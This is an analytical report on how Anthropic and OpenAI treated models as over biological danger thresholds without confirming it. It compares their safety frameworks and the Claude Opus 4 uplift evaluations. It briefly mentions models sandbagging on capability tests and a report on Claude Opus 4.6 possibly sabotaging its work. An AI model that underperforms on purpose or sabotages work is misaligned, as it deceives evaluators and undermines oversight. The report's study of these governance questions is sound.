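# Treating AI models as over a danger threshold without confirming it: precautionary designations at Anthropic and OpenAI

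## Capability thresholds and what it means to say a model crossed one

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie the protections around a model to its dangerous abilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework. Each names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the company promises stronger safeguards. In 2025 both companies released models under the safeguards meant for dangerous biological capability, while stating that they had not established that the models had this capability. In a precautionary designation of this kind, the developer treats the model as over the threshold because it cannot rule that out, without having confirmed it.

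Most of these frameworks are voluntary, but they are becoming more common and the law has begun to rely on them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's SB-53, a law on the most advanced AI models, penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. How a company words its thresholds, and who decides that a model has reached one, can therefore affect whether the company is penalised.

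### The if-then structure

A threshold works as a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguards Y in place before releasing it. The attraction is that a company can keep its weaker models under ordinary protections and reserve costly safeguards for the models that need them.

Anthropic's 2025 decision concerned the CBRN-3 threshold, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines it as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. A model at CBRN-3 needs the ASL-3 Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level), which protects against misuse by the model's users and theft of the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model without its maker's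 protections. Below the threshold, the ASL-2 Standard applies, under which Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and defends the weights against opportunistic thieves.

In each area of danger, OpenAI has a High threshold and a Critical threshold above it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what the novices would have had anyway.

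| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High (biology and chemistry) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| What the help is for | Making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
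| What the help is compared with | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 |
| Time and money assumed | Funding and up to a year | Not specified |
| What must be in place before release | ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft | Misuse safeguards and security controls at OpenAI's High standard |

The two definitions describe roughly the same concern, and Anterola and colleagues treat them as close enough to harmonise, but their differences matter in borderline cases. OpenAI's threshold covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's also covers deploying it. Anthropic worded its threshold as "create/obtain and deploy" in the main text but "obtaining, producing, or deploying" in the appendix. Under the appendix wording, a model that helped with only one of those steps would qualify.

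Both companies compare models against a baseline from a fixed year, so the threshold does not rise as everyone's tools improve. A model can exceed it even if it only matches what rivals already sell. OpenAI's baseline year is before the launch of ChatGPT, so all the help a modern chatbot gives counts as additional. Anthropic's is 2023, after the launch, and the company does not specify whether that year's "online resources" include the chatbots then available.

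Neither company puts a number on "significantly" or "meaningful". In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic concedes that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and mentions a confidential list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaces CBRN-3 with a threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons that have serious potential for catastrophic damage. This threshold no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, but the company still plans to keep its ASL-3 protections. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic as writing in April 2026 that, with the new threshold too, "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes".

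### Uplift, and why the tests are indirect

Both definitions rest on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the comparison tools alone. Developers can't measure this directly by asking two groups of novices to build a biological weapon, giving only one group the model, and counting the successes. The attempt would be a crime, and a success would create the danger in question. Developers instead use proxy evaluations, which test something measurable that stands in for the dangerous capability, such as exam questions, a written plan or harmless laboratory work.

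The choice of stand-in can change the answer a great deal. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) put 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Participants had no protocols or instructor and had to work out which materials to request. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models, while the other half could use the internet with AI models blocked.

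Only 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the evidence across tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The largest public trial of its kind is therefore compatible both with AI slightly hindering novices and with AI more than doubling their chances of success. Even a precise figure would not have settled whether a model was over a threshold, because neither company has specified how large a multiple counts as significant help.

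Written plans are a third kind of proxy. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led from Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts draft attack plans with and without a model. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some AI-assisted plans received expert-level ratings for instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological weapons. They insist on separating such early warning signals from confirmed findings. This rule is sensible, though even a good written plan is still some way from a working weapon.

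### Ruled out, confirmed, unresolved

Once the tests are in, a developer can find itself in one of three positions.

A developer may have ruled the capability out, meaning it has adequate evidence that the model is below the threshold by whatever margin its framework requires. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of Claude Opus 4, when it determined that the model did not need ASL-3 protections.

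A developer that says a model crossed a threshold may have confirmed the crossing. In one clear case, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity in April 2026 based on its test results, which included completing a simulated attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues describe this as a functioning threshold commitment, with a trigger, a result that plainly met it and documented consequences.

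The question may also stay unresolved because the evidence is too worrying or too thin for the developer to rule the capability out, but too weak to confirm it. Low scores do not automatically settle the question. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out the capability.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that recommends safeguards, can conclude that a model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or it can ask for more research. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company must act as though a model is over the threshold unless it has shown that the model is sufficiently far below it.

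All three positions describe what the developer knows. When a model's status is unresolved, the company releasing it cannot tell whether it would give real help to a novice weapon-maker. A precautionary designation changes the model's protections without resolving that uncertainty.

### What a crossing claim alleges

Critics, and sometimes insiders, may claim that a company released a model that had crossed a threshold. That claim alone does not accuse the company of wrongdoing, because both frameworks permit the release of such a model once the safeguards required by the "then" half of the promise are in place. To accuse the company, critics or insiders must also claim that those safeguards were missing or fell short.

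An accuser needs separate evidence for each part. Showing that the model crossed the threshold takes capability tests, preferably on a version without its trained refusals, which outsiders rarely get to use. Showing that the protections fell short requires knowing which ones were running and how well they worked. Much of that information is in the safeguards report, an internal document in which the developer argues that its protections meet the standard.

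The threshold must also be one that the model's own developer set. Anterola and colleagues report that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two. By OpenAI's definition, Mythos Preview had High capability in cybersecurity. But Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold, so this capability triggered nothing under its framework. One can reasonably call that a gap in Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic did not breach the policy.

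A breach can be procedural or substantive. A procedural breach is a promised step that the company skipped. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the steps included writing a report on the model's capabilities, sending it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member who oversees the policy), sharing the decision with the board, and notifying the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. A substantive breach is a failure to protect a dangerous model adequately. Either can happen without the other, since a company might forget to notify the government about a well-protected model, or complete every procedural step for a model whose safeguards a determined amateur can defeat.

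Procedural breaches are much easier to establish than substantive ones, because the evidence is a missing or late document. Establishing a substantive breach requires showing that the model is dangerous, which is hard to do with proxy tests. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for a third-party review about once a year, restricted to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The version that took effect in July 2026 kept this restriction but added a separate external review of the reports in which Anthropic assesses its models' risks. A clean compliance review would therefore show that the company had followed its procedures, but very little about whether the model was safe to release.

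### The announcements of 2025

Anthropic made a precautionary designation before OpenAI did, releasing Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard on 22 May 2025. It was the first Anthropic model to carry those protections. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require" them. It presented the move as a way to develop and refine the protections before it needed them. It would continue testing the model and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

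On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that a novice could get meaningful help from the model in causing severe biological harm.

GPT-5 followed on 7 August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with it, repeats the July sentence almost word for word, including its ending, "we have chosen to take a precautionary approach". GPT-5 passes each request to one of several models, and OpenAI applied the designation to gpt-5-thinking, the model that reasons at length before it answers.

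Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether its model had crossed the threshold, which implies that its inquiry was still under way and does not indicate which way the evidence leaned. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence", a high standard that leaves open the possibility that it had considerable evidence. Neither statement confirms that a model crossed the threshold or rules out the capability. Bengio and colleagues describe the year's releases similarly, reporting that several companies added safeguards after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

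Precautionary designations raise three questions. If a company applies its safeguards without determining whether the model has the dangerous capability, can it still be accused of breaching its own standard, or has it already answered that accusation? Does a threshold keep its meaning once developers treat models as over it without finding that they are? And how much freedom does a precautionary designation give a company to choose which safeguards count, when the same company writes the standard, builds the safeguards and judges whether they meet it?

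## What the frameworks require when a developer cannot tell

In 2025 Anthropic had a written rule for treating a model as over a threshold when it could not show that the model was far enough below it. OpenAI had no such rule but treated models the same way at its discretion. OpenAI could therefore stop doing so without breaking a promise, and outsiders had no written rule to check its decisions against.

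### Anthropic's burden of proof

Claude Opus 4 came out under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had taken effect eight days earlier. Under that version, Anthropic first checks whether a new model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested in full. A model qualifies if its gain on relevant tests matches what the company would expect from training with at least four times the computing power, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting have accumulated. Other models need no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asks for it.

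For a model that needs full testing, Anthropic must show that it is unlikely to reach any threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". These enhancements are techniques, such as fine-tuning, that a moderately resourced group could apply to the finished model. The showing has four parts:

1. Anthropic makes a compelling case that it has identified the likeliest and most damaging ways to misuse the model, and that no substantial risk lies outside its tests.
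2. It runs tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and checks that low scores come from the model's limits and not from faults in the tests.
3. It demonstrates that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker cannot get sufficiently useful results out of the model. They test a version without its trained refusals, since an attacker might bypass the refusals or steal the weights.
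4. It forecasts, informally, how far further training and better techniques will raise the scores before the next full round of tests.

The demand for strong evidence that a model lacks the relevant skills is hardest to meet when the model's scores are middling or a study is inconclusive, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was. Anthropic decided in advance that if it could not provide this evidence, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It must therefore show that a model is safe enough for ordinary protections. If it cannot, it must respond as it would to a confirmed crossing, by upgrading to the ASL-3 protections and checking that the model does not need stronger ones.

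In footnote 9 to this rule, Anthropic predicted that there could be a "substantial period" in which models are "not demonstrably close" to the threshold but the company is still "unable to rule out the risk to our satisfaction". An outsider therefore cannot infer from the ASL-3 label that a model is near the threshold, let alone over it. The model could equally be some way below the threshold, with tests too weak to show this.

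The rule was at least seven months old when Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The same sentence and footnote appear in version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect in October 2024. The version before that required a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the tested model and the danger level. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. In version 2.0 the company still allowed headroom for later improvements to a model but put no figure on it, so whether a model was "sufficiently" below the danger level became a matter of judgment.

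### The check against the next threshold

Anthropic's rule on unresolved cases has a limit. Before releasing a model under ASL-3, the company must use the same four-part procedure to show that the model is sufficiently far below the next threshold. For weapons, that threshold is CBRN-4, the ability to substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state that already has expert teams.

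If Anthropic also could not show that the model was below CBRN-4, by the same logic it would have to treat the model as over that threshold. It expected CBRN-4 to require an ASL-4 Standard, whose contents it had not yet published, and its policy would not allow release under ASL-3 alone. A precautionary designation at one level therefore depends on a finding that the model is below the next threshold. Anthropic had to determine whether Claude Opus 4 would help a state's experts build a weapon, even though it could leave that question open for an undergraduate. Anthropic said in its launch post that it had ruled out the need for more advanced protections.

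When Anthropic introduced version 2.0, it was still working out which capabilities would call for ASL-4. It added the upper threshold, CBRN-4, on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before the launch.

Anthropic's policy included a simpler way to show that a model was below its two thresholds for automated AI research. If a model could not carry out a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours, Anthropic would treat that as sufficient evidence that the model was below both thresholds, because those tasks are easier than the research the thresholds describe. The main text of the policy offered no such test for CBRN-3, so Anthropic had to argue directly that a model would not give a novice significant help.

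### Whether Anthropic had a choice

Anthropic's launch post contains two accounts of why Claude Opus 4 had ASL-3 protections. In explaining its policy, Anthropic wrote that it is "required" to apply a higher standard if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below one. A few paragraphs later, it wrote that the policy "allows" it to "err on the side of caution", and that it had "proactively decided" to launch the model with these protections.

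On a plain reading, the rule required Anthropic to make the precautionary designation. To release a model under ASL-2, the company had to establish that the model was far enough below CBRN-3, and on 22 May it had not done so. It is accurate to say that the policy "allows" the designation, but the word makes a required step sound voluntary.

Anthropic's version has some merit. The rule applies after full testing, once the company has determined that it cannot show the model is below the threshold. If testing was still under way, the rule did not yet apply, and Anthropic chose not to wait. It could have delayed the launch, kept testing and perhaps released the model later under ASL-2. Footnote 9 weakly supports this reading, since Anthropic wrote there that it would "choose to implement" the safeguards when it could not rule out the risk.

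However, the policy's list of permitted releases largely settles the question. Anthropic may release a model if it is sufficiently far below the thresholds, or if it is over one and the company has put the ASL-3 protections in place and ruled out the next threshold. The list does not include a model that is still under assessment and has only ASL-2 protections. So Anthropic could choose when to release Claude Opus 4 and how long to keep testing it, but to release it in May without showing that it was sufficiently far below the thresholds, the company needed at least the ASL-3 protections.

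Anthropic's treatment of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks more like a choice. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that the model did not cross AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Because Anthropic had found that the model was below the threshold, which it had not done for Claude Opus 4, the policy did not require it to produce the case about misaligned goals that it would have owed after a crossing. It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, in keeping with a promise it had made when it launched an earlier model.

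The distinction has several practical consequences:

- If the protections were a duty, a serious shortfall in them would breach the policy even if nobody ever proved the model dangerous. If they were voluntary, Anthropic could reply that it had fallen short of a standard the model might never have needed.
- In the launch post, Anthropic's condition for lifting the protections was that the model "has not surpassed" the threshold. The rule is stricter, because a return to ASL-2 requires the model to be *sufficiently far* below. A model just under the line would meet the condition in the post and fail the one in the policy.
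- When a model requires the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic may not train models of comparable or greater ability until that standard is in place. A voluntary upgrade would not trigger this limit.
- Anthropic's promise to notify the US government applied to models that needed more than ASL-2 protection. The company could argue that a model with voluntary protections did not "need" them.

Even on the stricter reading, Anthropic decides whether the duty applies. Its chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the showing succeeds, and footnote 9 refers to ruling out the risk "to our satisfaction". If they were easily satisfied, they could clear a doubtful model and the duty would not arise. The rule does at least require them to take personal responsibility for a positive claim of safety, which is harder to defend afterwards than silence. They did not make that claim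 in May 2025, so the duty applied.

### OpenAI's three listed outcomes

OpenAI's procedure begins in a similar way. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI assesses any release that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not cover. Staff run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed beforehand that suggests the model may have the dangerous capability. They compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which also weighs how reliable the tests are. OpenAI lists three possible next steps for the group:

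- It can determine that the model has crossed the threshold, and recommend that the company implement and assess the corresponding safeguards.
- It can determine that the model has not crossed the threshold, if the scores stayed below the indicative levels, and recommend no further action.
- It can ask for a "deep dive", such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or an assessment by an outside organisation.

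If a model's scores exceed the indicative level and a deep dive is inconclusive, the group lacks the evidence to find that the model crossed the threshold. The model also no longer meets OpenAI's condition for being cleared, and the group has already asked for more research. Anthropic's rule covers this situation, but none of the three steps on OpenAI's list does. Those steps do not include treating a model as High without a finding, which is what OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

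OpenAI may still have followed its framework, because the list opens with the words "These can include", so the group may recommend other steps. OpenAI also promised to begin work on safeguards if a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before a formal determination. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives an example from June 2025, when the company set out the safeguards it was strengthening as its models approached High capability in biology.

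That promise is weaker than Anthropic's rule in two respects. First, it would not apply in many unresolved cases, because a developer can be unable to rule out that a model will cross the threshold without thinking it likely. Second, OpenAI promised only to start work, and its requirement to have adequate safeguards in place before release applies to systems that reach High capability.

OpenAI wrote a precautionary default for one kind of doubt. If a model might be deliberately underperforming on its tests, which researchers call sandbagging, the company proposes to use a testing method that overcomes the problem or to assume "a conservative upper bound" on what the model can do. It has no similar instruction for cases where sandbagging isn't suspected but the tests are inconclusive.

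OpenAI could have based such an instruction on Anthropic's "act as though" rule, which had been in Anthropic's updated policy for six months when OpenAI revised its framework. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its capability and safeguards reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy, but it did not adopt the rule, which determines what happens when a capability report is inconclusive. OpenAI promised "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), but those commitments are not specific for a model whose status is uncertain.

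OpenAI's statement in July 2025 that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach" was therefore accurate. If it had released ChatGPT agent without the High safeguards because it lacked definitive evidence of High capability, a critic would have had to show that the model had that capability, or argue that OpenAI had ignored the purpose of its framework, because no rule prohibited a release on those grounds.

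OpenAI's leadership can also decide against caution, since it can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, under the oversight of a board committee. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of version 2, objects that OpenAI does not specify how much assurance safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If that is right, even a formal finding of High capability would leave the company considerable discretion over its safeguards.

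### How OpenAI wrote the practice down in 2026

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It describes the Preparedness Framework as still the "foundation" of OpenAI's approach. The new document is OpenAI's official framework under California's SB-53 and its public summary under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

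In the part on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was unable to rule this out, "out of an abundance of caution" and "even in the absence of direct evidence". It describes this in the past tense and as an example, so it could release the next model it is unsure about under ordinary protections without contradicting the statement. It is hard to see how a regulator could penalise a company under SB-53 for departing from a description of its past practice.

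The binding part is the sentence before it, where OpenAI commits to including "appropriate safety margins" when it reviews risks. A regulator could ask what margin OpenAI used for a particular model and why. But OpenAI sets no minimum margin, and it does not promise to make a precautionary designation whenever it cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The description of the evidence has also changed. In 2025 OpenAI said only that it lacked "definitive" evidence, while the newer wording refers to an absence of "direct" evidence. A designation made without direct evidence could rest on much less, so the newer wording makes the practice sound more cautious than the 2025 statements alone establish.

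OpenAI also explains in the governance framework why unresolved cases keep arising. It writes that some of its tests can help rule out a capability, but that passing them does not show that a model has it. For example, a model that fails badly on a written exam about laboratory troubleshooting is unlikely to be much use to a novice, but one that does well may or may not be able to guide a beginner through the work. Only other evidence, such as expert trials, can confirm that it has crossed the threshold. As models improve, more of them will pass such tests and remain in doubt.

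The safety margins in the EU code serve a similar purpose to Anthropic's requirement that a model be "sufficiently far" below a threshold. Developers who sign the code agree to leave room for error when they judge a risk acceptable, because tests may miss some of a model's abilities, those abilities may improve after testing, and safeguards may fail. The main difference is that Anthropic's margin applies to the model's capability before any protections, while the EU margin applies to the overall risk, including the risk that remains once protections are in place. A developer could therefore provide the EU margin by designating a model it is unsure about as over the threshold, by setting a lower trigger score, or by building stronger safeguards than it thinks necessary. Under the code, the developer chooses and justifies the size of the margin.

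On 7 August 2026 OpenAI applied the same reasoning at a higher level, announcing that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework has a broader trigger for that level, requiring additional safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical capability or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. The consequence is also harsher, because OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

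Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. The framework's text only partly supports this. It calls for extra safeguards when a model is forecast to reach Critical, which is different from being unable to rule that out. OpenAI tightened security, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused the internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter controls, but it did not announce a complete halt. Treating a model as over the High threshold means adding protections to a product, while at Critical it could mean stopping work. OpenAI took this graduated approach at Critical while it was still unsure whether Astra had crossed the threshold. It confirmed the crossing on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

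Both companies have since moved to replace the 2025 procedures. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite in progress. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework to codify the safety documentation it now wants before large training runs. That framework concerns how OpenAI develops models and does not by itself supply the missing rule for cases where the company cannot tell whether a model is over a threshold.

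### When a small probability is enough

Neither company publishes a formula for these decisions, but their reasoning resembles that of someone deciding whether to buy insurance. In an example with invented numbers, safeguards for a new model impose a burden of 1 unit, including engineering, computing power and the nuisance to legitimate biologists whose questions the filters block. The safeguards would avert harm worth 50 units if the model is over the threshold, and none if it is not.

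If *p* is the probability that the model is over, the safeguards avert 50 × *p* units of harm on average. They are worth having when this exceeds their cost, so when *p* is greater than 1/50, or 2%. In general, a developer should act when

*p* > cost of the safeguards ÷ harm they would avert.

| Probability that the model is over the threshold | Average harm averted | Cost of safeguards | Worth having? |
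|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| 2% | 1 | 1 | Break-even |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| 60% | 30 | 1 | Yes |

A developer that waited for a confirmed crossing would leave the models in the last two rows unprotected, even though safeguards are worth five times their cost at a 10% probability. OpenAI's promise to start work when a model "appears likely" to cross would probably not cover the 10% case. Anthropic's rule might, depending on what its executives accept as "unlikely". On these numbers, a developer that wants to rule out a capability has to show that its probability is below 2%, but not that it is zero.

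The break-even point depends on how well the safeguards work and what they cost. If they would stop only half the harm, they avert 25 units and the developer should act above 4%. If instead the developer has already built them for an earlier model and extending them costs only 0.2 units, it should act above 0.4%. OpenAI expects most of its releases to need few safeguards beyond those already in place. A company that has treated one model as over the threshold therefore has good reason to treat later models the same way, even if their test results are no more alarming.

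The harm figure in the example is much less certain than it looks. Estimates of the damage from a rare catastrophe can differ by factors of a hundred or more. The developer should act above a probability of 20% if the averted harm is 5 units, but above 0.02% if it is 5,000 units. Two careful people who agree about the model's abilities could still reach opposite decisions because they estimate the harm differently.

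The formula also assumes that the developer must act now and has only two options. In practice, the developer can postpone the release, run better tests, limit access to a small group of users or apply only some of the safeguards. More testing is worthwhile mainly if the result might change whether the company applies the safeguards.

Another difficulty is that the company bears most of the 1 unit of cost, while the public would suffer most of the 50 units of harm. A company that counted only the damage to itself, say 5 units in lawsuits and lost business, would leave the model unprotected until the probability passed 20%, which is ten times too high from the public's point of view.

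Most importantly, someone has to use judgment to turn a proxy test's score into a probability that the model would significantly help a real novice. At both companies, executives have the final say on that estimate. In the example, an estimate of 1% means no safeguards and 3% means full safeguards, but no existing biology test can tell the two apart. Anthropic's burden of proof helps, because the company must apply the safeguards for as long as the doubt persists. But the executives who decide when the doubt has ended work for the company that pays for the safeguards.

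## The biology tests that left the question open

Both companies published much of the evidence behind their 2025 decisions in the models' system cards. The results were worrying enough that neither company would say its model was below the threshold. But the results were mixed, and at least one trial could hardly have shown that a model was over the threshold.

Anthropic sorts its tests into "rule-out" and "rule-in" evaluations. A rule-out evaluation is a task that a dangerous model should be able to do, so a model that fails is probably below the threshold. A rule-in evaluation is a harder task, usually in a trial with human participants, and the model has to succeed reliably before the result counts as a sign of danger. Anthropic describes rule-in evaluations as much harder to run. It prioritized rule-out evaluations for Claude Opus 4, so it gathered much less evidence that could confirm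 the model was over the threshold than evidence that could clear it.

### Claude Opus 4

CBRN-3 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but almost all the published evidence is about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for radiological and nuclear risks, but it gives the company only high-level results, which Anthropic does not publish.

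In the main biological test, participants working in groups of eight to ten had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4, averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. All participants, including those with Claude, made critical failures.

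Anthropic expresses these results as multiples of the control group's score, which gives 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Its threat analysis had suggested that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven developers, lists this trial and none from the other six, although OpenAI published a study with novices the same month.

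| Test | Score that would count as reassuring | Score that would count as a sign of danger | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (multiple of control group's score) | 2.8 or less | 5 or more | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Virus-acquisition task 1 | Below 50% | Above 80% | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
| Virus-acquisition task 2 | Below 50% | Above 80% | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
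| Weapons-knowledge questions answered better than experts | None set | More than 80% (27 of 33) | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

The virus-acquisition tasks tested whether a model could work through a long process by itself using software tools. Anthropic developed them with Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science. A score between 50% and 80% called for further evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, above Anthropic's line for ruling the capability in, and 72% on the second. Anthropic wrote that these results increased its concern, but it did not treat them as confirmation that the model had crossed the danger threshold.

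There were reasons not to read too much into the scores. Both reflect the model's best work over five attempts, and a novice might not know which attempt to trust. Most of the improvement over earlier models also came from the computer design part of the tasks, not from the laboratory protocols. Still, the two main pieces of evidence conflicted. The planning trial result was just within the limit for acceptable risk, while the result on one of the virus tasks was just over the danger threshold.

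Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models about weapons development. Anthropic set no pass mark for this exercise, but asked the staff to report whether release without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the new safeguards, adds that some outside testers found Opus 4 "qualitatively differently" capable from any model they had tested before.

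The question sets were less useful. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, the danger line was 22.1%, the average score of expert virologists. Anthropic had already cleared Claude Sonnet 3.7 even though it passed that line, so passing could no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. For laboratory research, the line was human-level performance on all four sets of questions. Opus 4 reached that level on three but fell well short on interpreting figures. On the 33 weapons-knowledge questions, it did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic doubted that the human grading was reliable.

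Anthropic's decision to release Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 is harder to follow than its precautionary decision. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virus tasks, both in the middle zone. Anthropic pointed out that the model remained below the rule-in line, but under its own scheme the tasks could rule out the capability only if a model scored below 50%. Anthropic also had other evidence. Deloitte's experts found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7, and the model's result in the planning trial was low. However, that trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

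Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website assessing AI companies' safety claims, criticised this reasoning in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He objected that Anthropic did not explain which results the clearance depended on, and that being weaker than Opus 4 does not make a model safe. The second point seems logically right to me, but Anthropic's comparison with Sonnet 3.7 is stronger evidence than its comparison with Opus 4, because Anthropic had already cleared Sonnet 3.7.

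Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was far enough below CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state weapons programmes, largely on the grounds that it was similar to its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7. One outside expert spent two days testing it on weapon design and found it about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without refusals. On unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms, it averaged 45%, against 41% for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic called this result weak evidence because nobody knew what a dangerous score would be. On four of six computational biology tasks, every model Anthropic tested scored clearly below the rule-out line.

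### One score under two burdens of proof

The multiple of 2.53 from the planning trial leads to opposite decisions depending on what the developer has to prove.

Anthropic's policy required it to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and the trial did not show this. The result of 2.53 was only slightly below 2.8. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same 63% from the Opus 4 group would have put the multiple at 2.8. In a control group of ten, one participant scoring 25 points lower would have reduced the average by that much. Anthropic reports the control average as 25% ± 13%, so a shift of 2.5 points is well within the uncertainty. The policy also required room for later improvements, and the multiple had already risen by 1.0 since Sonnet 3.7.

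If Anthropic had instead needed to prove the model dangerous, the same result would have fallen far short. It was about half of the upper limit, every plan had critical failures, and Anthropic regards a written plan as much weaker evidence than a real attempt. A company that required such proof could have taken this trial as a reason to release Opus 4 with ordinary protections.

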